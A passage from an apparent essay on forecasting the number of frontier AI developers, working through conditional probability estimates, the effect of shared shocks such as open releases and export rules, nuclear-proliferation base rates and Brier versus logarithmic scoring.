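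| Source | Epoch AI's scores on 31 March 2029, or a substitute index named in advance |

The rule on actors would exclude Cursor's Composer 2, which Cursor built with help from Kimi. The six-month release period matters because a count on a single day could miss some companies. A company that releases a model every six months, each five months behind the frontier at release, is within six months of the frontier only for the first month after each release, so a single-day count would include it only one time in six.

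The question must also distinguish reaching the frontier at any time before a date from being there on that date. This mattered less for nuclear weapons, because states rarely gave them up. Suppose an outsider has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the frontier each year, and a developer at the frontier has a 30 per cent chance of dropping out. The chance that the outsider gets there at least once in five years is

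1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41,

but the chance that it is there at the end of the fifth year is only 0.23.

### From twenty candidates to two

Suppose a forecaster lists twenty companies and state programmes that could afford to compete but are not yet in range. Each one's chance of qualifying is

P(tries seriously) × P(gets the inputs, if it tries) × P(organises the work well enough, if it has tried and got them).

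With purely illustrative values, each candidate's probability of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. The expected number of successes among the twenty is then 20 × 0.1 = 2, whereas a forecaster who looked only at technical capacity would have predicted twenty.

Better evidence can replace each of these guesses. Multi-year budgets and completed training runs are signs of a serious attempt, while an announcement is a weak one. Forecasters can assess inputs by comparing the chips delivered and power connected with what the leaders use. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue is a clue to whether a company can sustain its spending. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

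Organisation is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. Hymans found that three of ten nuclear projects begun since 1970 succeeded, but that rate cannot replace the 0.4, because some of the projects failed for lack of inputs or under foreign pressure.

The second and third chances have to be conditional, as in the formula, because companies that try seriously are more likely to buy chips. If half of all candidates will have enough chips, but 80 per cent of those that try will, the correct product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the expected number rises to 3.2. Splitting the problem into more steps can also make success look too unlikely, and a forecaster can always think of another step. Six steps with a 70 per cent chance each give only a 12 per cent chance of success.

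Real candidates should have different probabilities, and the expected number of developers is their sum. Companies already at the frontier should have much higher probabilities than newcomers. If five of them each have a 90 per cent chance of staying in range, they add 4.5 to the two expected newcomers, for a total of 6.5.

The list also needs an entry for developers that nobody has thought of, since few people would have named Meituan. One Metaculus question partly covers such developers. It is about how many new AI laboratories will be among the leaders within two years of their founding, before 2030, and it appears as a related forecast on the page of *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023). In late 2025 forecasters gave a 41 per cent chance to none or one, 45 per cent to two or three, and 11 per cent to four or five.

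### When one event affects every candidate

An expected number of two says little about how far off the forecast might be. If the twenty outcomes are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the number varies around its average, is

√(20 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 1.3.

But AI developers depend on the same chips, published methods and government decisions. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a leading company publishes a frontier model along with its data and training methods. This raises the three chances to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.5, and each candidate's chance of success to 0.34. Otherwise, a strict export rule cuts the chance of getting the inputs to 0.1, so each candidate's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02. The average is still

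0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.1,

and the expected number of successes is still two. But it is now an average of 6.8 after the release and 0.4 under the export rule. The difference between these two cases contributes

0.25 × (6.8 − 2)² + 0.75 × (0.4 − 2)² = 7.68

to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Chance variation within each case adds 1.42. The standard deviation is therefore √9.10, or about 3.

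| | Independent candidates | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Chance of none | 12% | 50% |
| Chance of exactly two | 29% | 4% |
| Chance of five or more | 4% | 22% |

With the shared shock, the average is still two newcomers, but exactly two is a very unlikely result. A forecaster who published only the average would hide the most important part of the forecast: the number of newcomers will probably be either very small or fairly large. Publishing the two conditional forecasts, 6.8 and 0.4, would be more useful and would commit the forecaster in advance to how far the forecast should move when the news arrives.

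Some shocks could either raise or lower the number of frontier developers. A major open release, for example, gives followers better material to learn from but less reason to train their own models. If many candidates decided that the free model was good enough, the release could reduce the number of frontier developers.

### Which past cases could supply a base rate?

A base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases, is a useful check on a forecast made by multiplying guessed probabilities. But it is hard to choose which past cases count as similar. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note an argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the group it belongs to.

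Tetlock and colleagues had to choose which countries to count as nuclear candidates. They listed 21 suspects in 1988 and 21 in 1997, with much overlap, and asked which would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test. Within 25 years, three on the earlier list had done so (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and two on the later one (Pakistan and North Korea). That is 5 of 42, or 12 per cent. If the 1988 list had included about 200 countries, its rate would have been 1.5 per cent. India had already exploded a device in 1974, so counting it as a new case is debatable.

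The 12 per cent is close to the 10 per cent in the worked example only by coincidence, because the nuclear figure is for a 25-year period and a fixed threshold.

Other technologies from about the same time spread much further than the bomb. Robichaud mentions jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers. They are good comparisons for the use of AI but not for its development. People fly in jets almost everywhere, yet only a few companies make the engines for large airliners.

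Advanced chips may be a closer match for frontier AI, because their makers also have to keep improving or fall behind. Horowitz and Kahn note that one company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. This suggests that the number of frontier AI developers could shrink as each generation becomes more expensive. But a chip factory is much harder to copy than a training method, so AI followers should find it easier to stay close to the leaders. Klyman and Piliero suggest cyber weapons, outer space and biological weapons as other guides to policy. These are less useful for counting developers, because states hide much of their work on cyber and biological weapons.

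AI's own short history is probably the best starting point for a forecast. In April 2023, a question on the prediction market Manifold listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as frontier laboratories. It listed Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face among those that could join them with about ten times as much training compute. In late 2026, three of the four frontier laboratories are still competing for the lead, and one of the four challengers, Meta, is at or near the frontier. The list omitted xAI, which Elon Musk had not yet announced, and all Chinese companies. The sample is tiny, but it supports giving incumbents a much higher chance than challengers of being at the frontier.

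Forecasters could get a better base rate by counting how many producers stayed within a fixed lag of the leader from year to year in several technologies, such as chips, jet engines and supercomputers. They should choose the technologies before looking at the results, since it is easy to find one that supports any given forecast.

### What keeping score would add

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked small groups of specialists and educated non-specialists for the chances of nuclear proliferation within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the specialists did so less. The specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the non-specialists (lower is better). Someone who always gave the actual overall frequency would have scored about 0.08. When they put the chance above 50 per cent, specialists were wrong 23 per cent of the time and non-specialists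 45 per cent.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists' advantage over non-specialists grew with the length of the forecast. When 25-year forecasts were compared in pairs, one about a country that went nuclear and one about a country that did not, specialists had given the higher chance to the right country 97 per cent of the time and non-specialists 89 per cent. But specialists were no better at forecasting changes to national borders. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* suggests that proliferation may be technical enough for expertise to matter more. The study was small, most of the countries were easy to rule out, and only three states became declared nuclear powers. Even so, it shows that expertise in one subject does not guarantee accuracy in another, so AI specialists need to establish their own forecasting record.

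Forecasters could build that record faster by scoring the three steps separately. If a company fails to reach the frontier, that result alone does not show whether the forecaster misjudged its intentions, its inputs or its management. Recording whether it made a large training run, how many chips it had and how good the model was would help locate the error. Forecasters should also be compared with a simple rule, such as predicting that next year's frontier developers will be the same as this year's, to see whether their judgment improves on it.

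Shared shocks mean that a record grows more slowly than the number of scored forecasts suggests. In the example with the open release and the export rule, the correlation between any two candidates' outcomes is about 0.21. For estimating the average success rate, twenty such outcomes are worth only

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.21) ≈ 4

independent ones. Forecasters therefore need results from several years, and cannot make up for a short record by adding more companies.

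The choice of scoring rule also matters if missing a newcomer would be a serious mistake. Suppose an obscure company reaches the frontier after one forecaster gave it a 10 per cent chance and another gave it 1 per cent. Their Brier scores are similar, at 0.81 and 0.98. Their logarithmic scores, calculated as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, are 2.3 and 4.6. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for rare disasters because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss them.
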